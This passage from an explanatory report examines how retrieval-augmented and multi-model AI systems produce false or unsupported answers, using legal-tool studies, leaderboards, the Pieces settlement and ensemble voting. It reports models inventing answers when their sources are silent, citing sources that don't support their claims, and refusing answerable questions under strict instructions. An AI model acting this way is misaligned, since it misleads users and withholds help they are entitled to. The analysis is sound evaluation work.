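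How closely the passages match the question also matters. Fasolino's passages were off-topic, so they were easy to recognise as useless. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models a harder test, with questions about features of the game Minecraft that were newer than the database. For a question about how much protection copper horse armour gives, the search found pages on iron, gold and diamond armour. One model replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and so gave no protection. It treated a gap in its sources as a fact about the game, as the test system did with Green Fields.

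In that experiment, a single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 set-ups, compared with using no passages. However, when Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more searches, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention. More material on the subject may make a model more confident without giving it the missing fact. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better at abstaining.

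An instruction to abstain when information is lacking can fail on Setiawan's misleading passages because they do contain an answer, but a false one. Of the answers that the models gave under this instruction, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the answer rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%. The old supply contract creates the same problem without any tampering, and other models that read it may well repeat "60 days" too.

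Setiawan also tried asking each model the question again without the passages, and having it abstain if it was confident of a different answer. This cut the answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The check also depends on the model knowing something about the subject. A model usually has no independent knowledge of a private contract, so the check would do little to catch an outdated notice period.

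These results come from small models. Larger ones may follow instructions better or notice more inconsistencies, but even a careful reader has no reason to doubt a convincing outdated document.

Strict instructions can also make a model refuse questions unnecessarily. Fasolino's model scored 77.6% with properly retrieved passages, lower than it scored with no passages. When the search missed the answer, the model declined questions it could have answered from memory, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. *MuninAI* (2026) also found that a single search did worse than no search with all three models tested, and with two of them the cause was unnecessary refusals. These refusals matter little for questions about private records, since the model couldn't have known the answer anyway. For general questions, a company may prefer to let the model use its own knowledge and label the answer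 as unsupported by the database.

Most of these tests also treat each response as either an answer or a refusal, but real questions often have several parts. If an employee asks for the notice period and the exit fee, and the passages cover only the period, the best response gives the period and declines to state the fee. A system that refuses the whole question withholds the notice period, while one that answers both parts has to invent a fee. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that tests scoring one answer per question can't show which parts a system handled well.

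### How the errors add up

A short formula combines these failures. Let s be the chance that the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer correctly. Let e1 be the chance of a wrong answer when they are sufficient, and e0 the chance of a wrong answer when they aren't. Then

error = s·e1 + (1 − s)·e0

Suppose the search supplies sufficient passages for 90% of questions, the model gets 3% of those questions wrong, and it gives a wrong answer to 40% of the rest instead of declining. These values are illustrative, but they aren't far-fetched. In *DeclineCraft*, the search returned the needed passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions. The total is

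0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.027 + 0.04 = 0.067

or 6.7% of all questions. The 10% of questions with insufficient passages cause more than half of the errors. Even so, perfect retrieval (s = 1) would still leave an error rate of 3%, because the model sometimes misreads passages that contain the answer.

The formula also shows why the best model depends on search quality. In the hand-labelled test by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to 3.2% of questions with sufficient passages and 36.5% of those without. GPT-4o's figures were 12.7% and 15.4%. If the search finds sufficient passages for 90% of questions, these rates imply total errors of about 6.5% for Claude and 13% for GPT-4o. If it finds them for only half, GPT-4o does better, with errors of about 14% compared with 20% for Claude. Both models are old and the test was small, but the same reversal could happen with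 current models. A company should therefore compare models using its own search and documents.

The value of e0 is an average over different failures. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, 8 have passages without the answer and 2 have only an outdated document. If the model wrongly answers 30% of the 8 and 80% of the 2, it makes 4 errors in those 10 questions, which gives the 40% used above. If a better instruction to abstain cuts the 30% to 5% but doesn't reduce errors from outdated documents, the overall error rate falls from 6.7% to 4.7%. Outdated documents then cause about a third of the remaining errors, and the company can remove those only by correcting the database.

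## How often do database-grounded systems give false or unsupported answers?

The 6.7% error rate in the last example came from assumed values. Some of the most detailed measurements of products on the market are of legal research tools. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested three assistants that answer from their publishers' databases: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without a database for comparison.

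### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on the court or the date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before running them, so it could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

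They count an answer as hallucinated if it contains anything untrue, or if it cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply to the question. An accurate answer is true and has valid citations for its main claims. The remaining answers are incomplete, meaning the tool declined, gave an irrelevant reply or gave a true answer without a source.

Under this definition, "60 days" with a citation to the 2022 supply contract is a hallucination, because the amendment replaced that clause. "90 days" with a citation to the payment clause is also a hallucination, while "90 days" without a citation is incomplete. Many computer scientists would call the "60 days" answer grounded because it matches the passage the model received.

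Three graders with legal expertise each scored a share of the answers by hand. A fourth then scored a random sample of 48 without seeing the earlier scores and agreed with them on 41 (85.4%).

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
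| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the study's chart as reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. All three legal tools hallucinated less often, so their databases probably helped. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing the same model with and without a database. The rate fell only from 43% to 33%. The comparison is still rough, because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from declining to answer and may have raised its error rate.

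The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement came from answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but it gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated. When the two Thomson Reuters tools responded, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

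With 202 questions, chance could move these overall rates by about 5 to 7 percentage points in either direction. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be due to chance alone.

Many of the errors were hard to spot. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. The tool also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The team suspects that Westlaw's software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out any case marked as overruled. If so, the safeguard leaves the error in the answer but removes the citation that would help a lawyer find it.

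The tools also failed at different stages. The team compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and could assign it more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Mistakes in reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 61% of those from Westlaw. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose model often misread the relevant documents it was given.

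Answer length may explain some of Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements has a 26% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.97^10), and an answer with 20 has a 46% chance.

### The publishers' replies

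The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool answers only from Practical Law, a collection of guides, templates and checklists, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Critics objected that the team had compared it with Lexis+ AI, which also searches case law and statutes. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters said that legal research of this kind was "not its intended use" and that Westlaw's tool was the right one to test.

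Thomson Reuters had refused the team's three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, but provided access after the study came out. The team ran the same questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's own summary, added the results on 30 May. The objection was partly right, since Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. But Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

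Thomson Reuters's own figure of about 90% accuracy came from a reply by Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw. He said the company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study found a higher error rate because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

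The results don't fit that explanation well. The questions with false premises are probably the least typical of everyday research, but they made up only 11% of the test, and the tools were most accurate on them. The tools did worse on the categories closest to lawyers' ordinary work. Dahn may still be right that customers' questions are easier on average, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions. They said their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

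Counting incomplete answers as accurate wouldn't explain the whole gap either. If Thomson Reuters had done that for Westlaw, the Stanford figure would have risen from 42% to 67%, still far below 90%. The company's graders may have accepted answers with small errors, but outsiders can't check without the questions and grading rules.

LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that the team had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". It repeated its promise that "linked" citations, which users can click to see the source, are hallucination-free, and said that it could not validate the citations without a link. The answer about Judge Wilgarten was consistent with this promise, because the cited case was real. LexisNexis also said that it had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after most of the testing. The new version may well have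 been better, but the announcement alone doesn't show by how much.

The two sides later moved closer on terminology. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn, the Westlaw manager, proposed talking about "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Dahn had earlier said on a LawNext podcast that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", then talked about made-up case names and statutes. That claim could be true of invented cases even if a third of Westlaw's answers contained some other error.

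### Later tests of legal tools

In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three other legal research products (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) and ChatGPT. LLRX reports that the legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80%, and human lawyers 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared curated legal databases with the open internet, and no model answered from memory alone. Scores dropped by 14 percentage points on questions that required surveying the law in many states.

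These scores are higher than those in the Stanford study. Models did improve between the two tests, but the questions and products were different, so the gap doesn't measure that improvement. When accuracy is 80%, some of the other 20% of answers may be incomplete rather than false.

In a randomized trial that LLRX also describes, Schwarcz and colleagues gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with RAG, turned in work with about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without RAG produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial measured hallucinations in the finished work, after students could correct the tool's mistakes. For a company whose staff check the answers, this measure may be more useful than the tool's own error rate.

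### Tests that supply the document

Companies choosing a model often look at faithfulness tests instead. In these tests, the model receives a document, and the grader checks whether the document supports everything in the response. The model doesn't search a database, so the tests can't detect a missing passage or a document that a later one has replaced.

Vectara, which sells RAG and hallucination-detection software, runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind. Since late 2025, it has used more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Each model has to summarise every article without using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, here meaning unsupported content. If a model says it can't summarise an article, Vectara reports the refusal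 separately and doesn't count it towards the hallucination rate.

In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. This may be because models built for reasoning add more inferences of their own, which the instructions forbid. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). If the detector is right, about one in ten summaries by these models contained something the article didn't support.

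The leaderboard may not include the newest models. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, that Vectara had not yet tested on the new articles as of May 2026.

In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, models also answer from a supplied document. A February 2026 guide quoted by Lenz lists Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental first with 83.6% and Gemini 1.5 Flash second with 82.9%. Those models were already old by then, so the scores are of little use for choosing a current one.

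Of the tests so far, the one by Leung and colleagues is the most like searching a company's own documents. Their system had to find the passages itself, and it got about 27% of its answers wrong. That rate is much higher than most of Vectara's, but the models, questions and grading all differed, so the gap doesn't show how many errors the search adds.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

GPT-4's hallucination rate in law depends on what people ask. LLRX reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of legal questions in an earlier Stanford study, *Large Legal Fictions*, compared with 43% in the test by Magesh and colleagues. The earlier study used over 800,000 questions that a computer could check, many of them about obscure lower-court cases. The later test used mostly open-ended questions and a newer version of GPT-4, so neither figure is a general rate for legal questions.

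Unanswerable questions can affect the measured error rate even more. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 5% of the questions that its database can answer, and to 40% of those it can't. The measured error rate will be 5% if the test has only answerable questions, but 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% if a fifth of them are unanswerable. Employees can't know in advance what the database contains, so they will ask some questions it can't answer, and a test without such questions will usually make a system look better than it is. LLRX describes tests by Anna Guo in which tools invented answers when information was missing from a contract, for example because someone had redacted the limit on liability.

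A low error rate can also hide low coverage. In an August 2025 copy of Vectara's old leaderboard, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarised only 89.5% of the articles. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% and summarised all of them. A model that declines the hardest articles skips the ones where it would probably make the most mistakes.

Some benchmarks try to solve this by combining errors and refusals in one score. According to CodingFleet, the Omniscience Index from Artificial Analysis rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise a model for saying it doesn't know. It tests what models know from training, but a company could score a database system in the same way. However, very different systems can get the same score. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a system that gets 60% right and 40% wrong scores 20,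 and so does one that gets 20% right and refuses the other 80%. A hospital would probably prefer the second system, but a company helping staff find the holiday policy might prefer the first.

The choice of grader can change a result substantially. The same copy of Vectara's old leaderboard gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high a hallucination rate of 0.8%, but another leaderboard that Vectara helped to build gave it 12.52%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The second leaderboard uses a language model as the grader and shows it examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The grader isn't the only difference, because the second leaderboard covers question answering and writing from tables of data as well as summaries. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the team developed it because of limitations in existing automatic detectors,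 so there is some reason to doubt the old leaderboard's low figures.

Human graders avoid some of these problems, including the risk that an LLM judge makes the same errors it is grading. But they are slower, and they also disagree with each other. In the Stanford study, the fourth person to grade the answers put about one in seven in a different category, even with written rules. When graders disagree that often, a difference between 98% and 99% accuracy may reflect who did the grading.

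Secondhand reports of the figures can also conflict. Lenz quotes a March 2026 article that gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a hallucination rate of about 3% on Vectara's leaderboard, while Intelligibberish gives 10.6% for the same model in the same month. The article Lenz quotes describes a test with short documents, so its figure may come from the older document set. A buyer who sees "3% on Vectara" needs to know which version of the test produced it to interpret the figure.

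### How much testing a claim needs

A simple formula gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test, meaning one that found no errors. If the true error rate is p, each randomly chosen answer has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that n answers are all right is

(1 − p)^n

The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any error rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

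p ≈ 3/n

If 200 checked answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. Dividing 3 by a claimed maximum error rate gives the number of error-free answers needed to support the claim.

| Claimed error rate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 |
| Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 |

Almost any company can support the first two claims, but supporting the last one takes an enormous amount of reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs five minutes to compare an answer with its sources, checking 300,000 answers takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

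Finding even one error increases the number of answers a vendor must test to support the same claim. The upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n with one error among n answers, and about 6.3/n with two. A vendor who finds one error in 300,000 answers can therefore claim a rate below about 1.6 in 100,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs roughly 470,000 answers with no more than one error.

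The formula assumes that the answers are a random sample of those users will receive. Two hundred questions about the same contract provide much less evidence than 200 questions from across the company, because one outdated clause could affect all of them or none. The result also stops applying when the vendor changes the model or the company loads new documents. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' responses changed during their study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI.

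The formula also assumes that the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3/(c × n). For example, if a grader who catches half of all errors finds none in 200 answers, the test shows only that the error rate is below 3%. A grader who checks only the retrieved passages will miss nearly all errors like the 60-day answer. For those errors c is close to zero, so even a very large test with no reported errors provides almost no evidence that they are rare.

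### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment from their medical records. In August 2023, the company announced that it had produced more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It guaranteed the rate in its contracts and said it was "on track" for fewer than one error in a million summaries.

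The company later advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These two limits are equal, and each is a hundredth of the 2023 figure.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law. In a press release on 18 September 2024, his office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. It alleged that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety.

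Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which doesn't mention the safety of its products. The company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations under a system that ranks them by severity, and that the industry has no common system for doing so.

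The settlement included no fine. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces must explain what any advertised measure means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their intended uses and their known risks. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) explains that the agreement bars the company from making misleading claims about accuracy. The duties last until 2029, though Pieces says the attorney general can end them after one year on request.

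Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was wrong. Under the formula, the claim needed about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without a severe error. Pieces had written more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had enough to sample, but someone would have had to check each sampled summary against the patient's record. If the company had relied on doctors and nurses to report mistakes, for example, any summary whose errors they missed would have counted as correct.

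The word "severe" also narrows the claim. A summary that gives the wrong date for a routine scan might not count, so a hospital could see many more errors than the advertised rate suggests. A hospital that knows how "severe" is defined and how many summaries were checked can work out what the evidence supports. For example, a review of 3,000 randomly chosen summaries that found no severe errors would have supported the company's 2023 figure of 0.1%, but not the figure it advertised later.

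## How does comparing several models expose a fabricated answer?

Checking enough answers by hand to prove a low error rate takes a lot of staff time. Software can compare the models' answers to every question, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance.

A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose three models have to give the notice period without seeing any documents. Each has to invent a number, and they may well write 30, 60 and 90 days. If someone asks them for the capital of France, all three will write Paris. When models give conflicting answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake.

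Comparing models is more likely to expose a fabricated answer when many wrong answers are plausible. A model could invent thousands of different case names, so two models are unlikely to make up the same one. Invented notice periods match more often because they cluster around a few round numbers. If two models each independently guess 30 days half the time, 60 days 30% of the time and 90 days 20% of the time, their guesses will match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always agree.

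### Votes and the spread of answers

The simplest design is a majority vote. Software sends the question to each model, converts the answers to a standard form and returns the most common one. A developer can also require more agreement. With five models, for example, the system might answer only if at least four agree, and otherwise pass the question to a person.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the software first groups them by meaning. Simple rules can do this for numbers and multiple-choice options, but ordinary sentences usually need another model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. This can be hard to judge because similar phrases can differ slightly in meaning. For example, three months before 31 December is 30 September, while 90 days before it is 2 October.

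Once the answers are in groups, the software can measure how widely they are spread. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) use entropy, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they scatter:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the sum runs over all the groups. If two models answer 90 days and one answers 60, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. With natural logarithms,

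H = −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3) ≈ 0.27 + 0.37 = 0.64

Three different answers would give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. The developer chooses a cutoff, and the system declines to answer when the entropy is above it. A cutoff of 0.5 would require all three models to agree, while a cutoff of 0.7 would accept a split of two to one.

With only three answers, entropy adds nothing to a count of the votes. It is more useful when there are more answers. Till and colleagues collect about 40 per question, split evenly among the models. Suppose 20 of 40 answers are "90 days". If the other 20 are all "60 days", the entropy is 0.69. If they are 20 different numbers, it is 2.19. The leading answer has half the votes in both cases, but the second pattern looks much more like guessing.

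Researchers first applied this measure to repeated answers from a single model. That approach, like Retab's five calls to the same model, misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Adding other models helps if they don't share the mistake, because their answers raise the entropy and may outvote the wrong one. But on a specialised question, several models that share a mistake may outvote one that answers correctly.

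### Claims, drafts and parallel reports

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an invented detail, so some systems compare answers claim by claim. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes one such system, Amazon's FINCH-ZK. It starts with a draft from one model, then puts reworded versions of the question to several models and collects their answers, ten in the main set-up. A judge model compares each sentence of the draft with each of these answers and scores the pair 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither.

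Suppose the draft puts the notice period at 60 days. If seven of the ten answers contradict this, two don't mention notice and one supports it, the sentence's average score is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.8, assuming equal weights. The software flags sentences with high scores, and a model rewrites them using the evidence against them. In one example, FINCH-ZK flagged only the sentence in a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that placed his doctorate at Berkeley instead of Brandeis.

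In the last step, a model combines the corrected draft with material from the other answers. This added facts about Lamport that were missing from the draft, including that he created the typesetting system LaTeX. The addition was true, but combining the answers gives the model another chance to introduce an error.

In another design, one model writes a draft and a second reviews it. The reviewer can comment on a long report without writing its own, which keeps the cost down. However, it sees the draft before forming a judgement, so its approval isn't the same as reaching the answer independently.

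A system can also have two models each write a complete report, and then summarise where the reports agree and differ. This keeps the answers independent but leaves the reader to resolve the differences. If only one report mentions a fee for leaving the supply contract early, the model that wrote it may have invented the fee, or the other model may have overlooked it.

### What agreement would achieve if errors were independent

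Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they pick the same one of three wrong answers a third of the time. Then:

- Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions.
- Both give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33% of questions.
- They therefore agree on about 81.3% of questions, and 0.33 / 81.3 ≈ 0.4% of the agreed answers are wrong.

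Accepting an answer only when both models agree cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.4%, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Out of 1,000 questions, a single model would answer 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The pair would answer 810 correctly and about 3 wrongly, and leave 187 unanswered. On 180 of those 187, one of the models would have the right answer, but the software can't tell which. If a person spent five minutes on each unanswered question, that would add nearly 16 hours of work.

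Adding a third model changes the trade-off. The table uses the same assumptions, with each model that errs equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100% | 10% |
| Two models, both must agree | 81.3% | 0.4% |
| Three models, at least two must agree | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| Three models, all must agree | 72.9% | 0.015% |

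For many companies, requiring two of the three models to agree would be the best of these rules, because it removes about 90% of the errors and leaves few questions unanswered. A bank checking contract terms might prefer to require all three to agree and pay people to handle the questions on which they don't.

The error rates would be higher for yes-or-no questions, because any two wrong answers match. With two models, 1.2% of the agreed answers would be wrong. The rates would be higher still if the models tended to make the same mistakes, as real models often do.

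Real coverage can also be much lower than in the table. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking platform Lenz gave five leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, 1,000 claims that its users had submitted since May 2026. The models could search the web and rated each claim on a five-point scale from True to False. Of the 997 claims that all five models rated, they agreed unanimously on only 37%, and at least four agreed on about 61%.

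All five ratings were within one step of each other, such as True and Mostly True, on about 77% of the claims. One model chose True and another chose False on only 3%. A system that accepted neighbouring ratings would therefore answer about twice as many questions as one that required an exact match. The study doesn't show how many errors either rule would accept, because Lenz had no correct ratings to compare the models' ratings with.

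### Do teams beat their best member?

A team of models can easily do better than its typical member and still do worse than its best one. Till and colleagues compared teams with both. They formed 586 teams from 15 open models, grouping strong models of similar ability, and tested them on 11 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and virology. Each team and each single model gave the same number of answers per question, so the teams had no advantage from extra attempts.

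| Measure | Average gain over the middle member | Average gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chosen answer | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones by entropy | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy after declining the least certain questions | 5.4% | 2.8% |

These are relative gains, so if a team's best member scored 75%, a gain of 1.3% would bring the team to about 76%. The gains over the best member are small but fairly consistent, with 92% of the teams beating their best member on accuracy. The larger figures are a fair guide to what a company would gain from a team if it doesn't know which model suits its questions, but a company that has tested the models and picked the best one should expect gains closer to the smaller figures.

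When Till and colleagues grouped models only by similar ability, weak ones included, just 68% of the teams beat their best member at telling right answers from wrong ones. Weak models often disagree with correct answers, which raises the entropy and makes those answers look doubtful.

Plain voting did worse in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, where Kallem (2026) tested three small open models on 800 questions from four benchmarks. A majority vote was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for picking one of the models at random for each question and 55.6% for always using the best model for each benchmark.

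Kallem then trained a separate program to choose among the three answers, using signs such as how similar the answers were, how confident each model was and how well each had done on similar questions. This program scored 60.3%. On a group of questions about common misconceptions, it chose false but plausible answers 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the vote.

The result suggests that a system should give more weight to models with better records, but the evidence is thin. The models were small, and one of Kallem's examples describes two truthful models outnumbered by a larger group, which can't happen with only three models. A company using this method would need training questions with known answers (Kallem used about 3,200) and would have to retrain the program whenever it replaced a model.

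### Stricter voting

A vote can show which answers to trust even if it doesn't improve them. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) had copies of a small Llama 3 model extract three facts about patients' hearts from 500 clinical reports. They then raised the number of copies that had to agree before the system gave an answer.

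| Fact extracted | Accuracy of one copy | Accuracy of agreed answers under strict voting |
|---|---|---|
| How much blood the left ventricle pumps out per beat | 94% | 98% |
| Severity of mitral valve narrowing | 85% | 94% |
| Severity of mitral valve leakage | 70% | 93% |

The gain for valve leakage is large, but the system had to decline more questions to achieve it. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe this loss of coverage as relatively modest. All the copies were the same model, so these results support voting in general but don't show that voting among different models works better.

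The study also proves a limit on what voting across repeated runs of one model can do. Suppose a model given both the supply contract and the amendment writes "60 days" on 55% of runs, the correct "90 days" on 40% and something else on the rest. Taking the most common answer from 50 runs lowers the chance of getting the right one from 40% to about 12%, and more runs would bring it close to zero. Voting therefore improves accuracy when the model's most common answer is right and reduces it when that answer is wrong.

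This is the best argument for using different models. A second model may tend to answer 90 days, and its votes can then reveal a disagreement that more runs of the first model would hide.

### How well claim-by-claim checking works

Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on 847 answers in which people had marked the errors. It flagged 53% of the answers that contained errors, and 84% of its flags were right. A reader could therefore take a flag seriously, but couldn't assume an unflagged answer was correct.

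The F1 score combines these two figures, and is high only when a system both finds most errors and raises few false alarms. FINCH-ZK scored 65.1. When all the comparison answers came from a single model, its score fell to 62.0, the same as SelfCheckGPT, an existing method based on repeated answers from one model. Using different models therefore added about three points. The advertised improvement of up to 39% is a relative gain over a much weaker method, in which GPT-4 judged each sentence without other answers for comparison.

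They also measured whether the corrections improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Vote among repeated answers from that model | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Vote across several models | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| FINCH-ZK | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The vote across models helped Llama but not Claude. Llama was the weaker model, so it had more to gain from a vote that included stronger ones. FINCH-ZK helped both, and when it used only Claude's own answers for comparison, Claude's accuracy fell back to 71.7%. This suggests that the other models produced the gain, but the 4.1-point difference amounts to only eight questions on this test.

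In a further trial, three people compared original and improved answers to 50 everyday questions and preferred the improved version for 42. The improved answers were about 50% longer, and the reviewers liked the added detail, so their preference doesn't measure accuracy alone.

The full process cost 12 to 40 times as much as a single answer. In the most expensive set-up, each question cost about 39 cents and took about 38 seconds, compared with 1 cent and 11 seconds for a single answer. Most companies could afford this for a contract dispute, but probably not for every question to a customer-service chatbot.

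### Microsoft's Critique and Council

In March 2026, Microsoft added two multi-model features to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports from the web and a company's files. In the first, Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's product roadmap (2026). A Microsoft executive quoted in The Letter Two's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Cowork to Frontier Program, Upgrades Researcher With Multi-Model Intelligence* (2026) expected that the models would eventually be able to swap roles. Microsoft first planned a general release for July 2026, then moved it to December in a later roadmap update.

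In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand (2026) explains that the reviewer looks for errors and also checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request and whether each key claim has a precise citation. The reviewer then produces an improved version of the report.

The second feature, Council, has GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. The user can still read both reports in full, according to Microsoft's help page. This is useful for a question with no single right answer, such as whether to enter a new market, because a vote would hide the reasons for disagreement.

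Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks based on real requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded each report against a list of criteria for that task. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO study, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also reports this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 for Critique and 50 for Perplexity.
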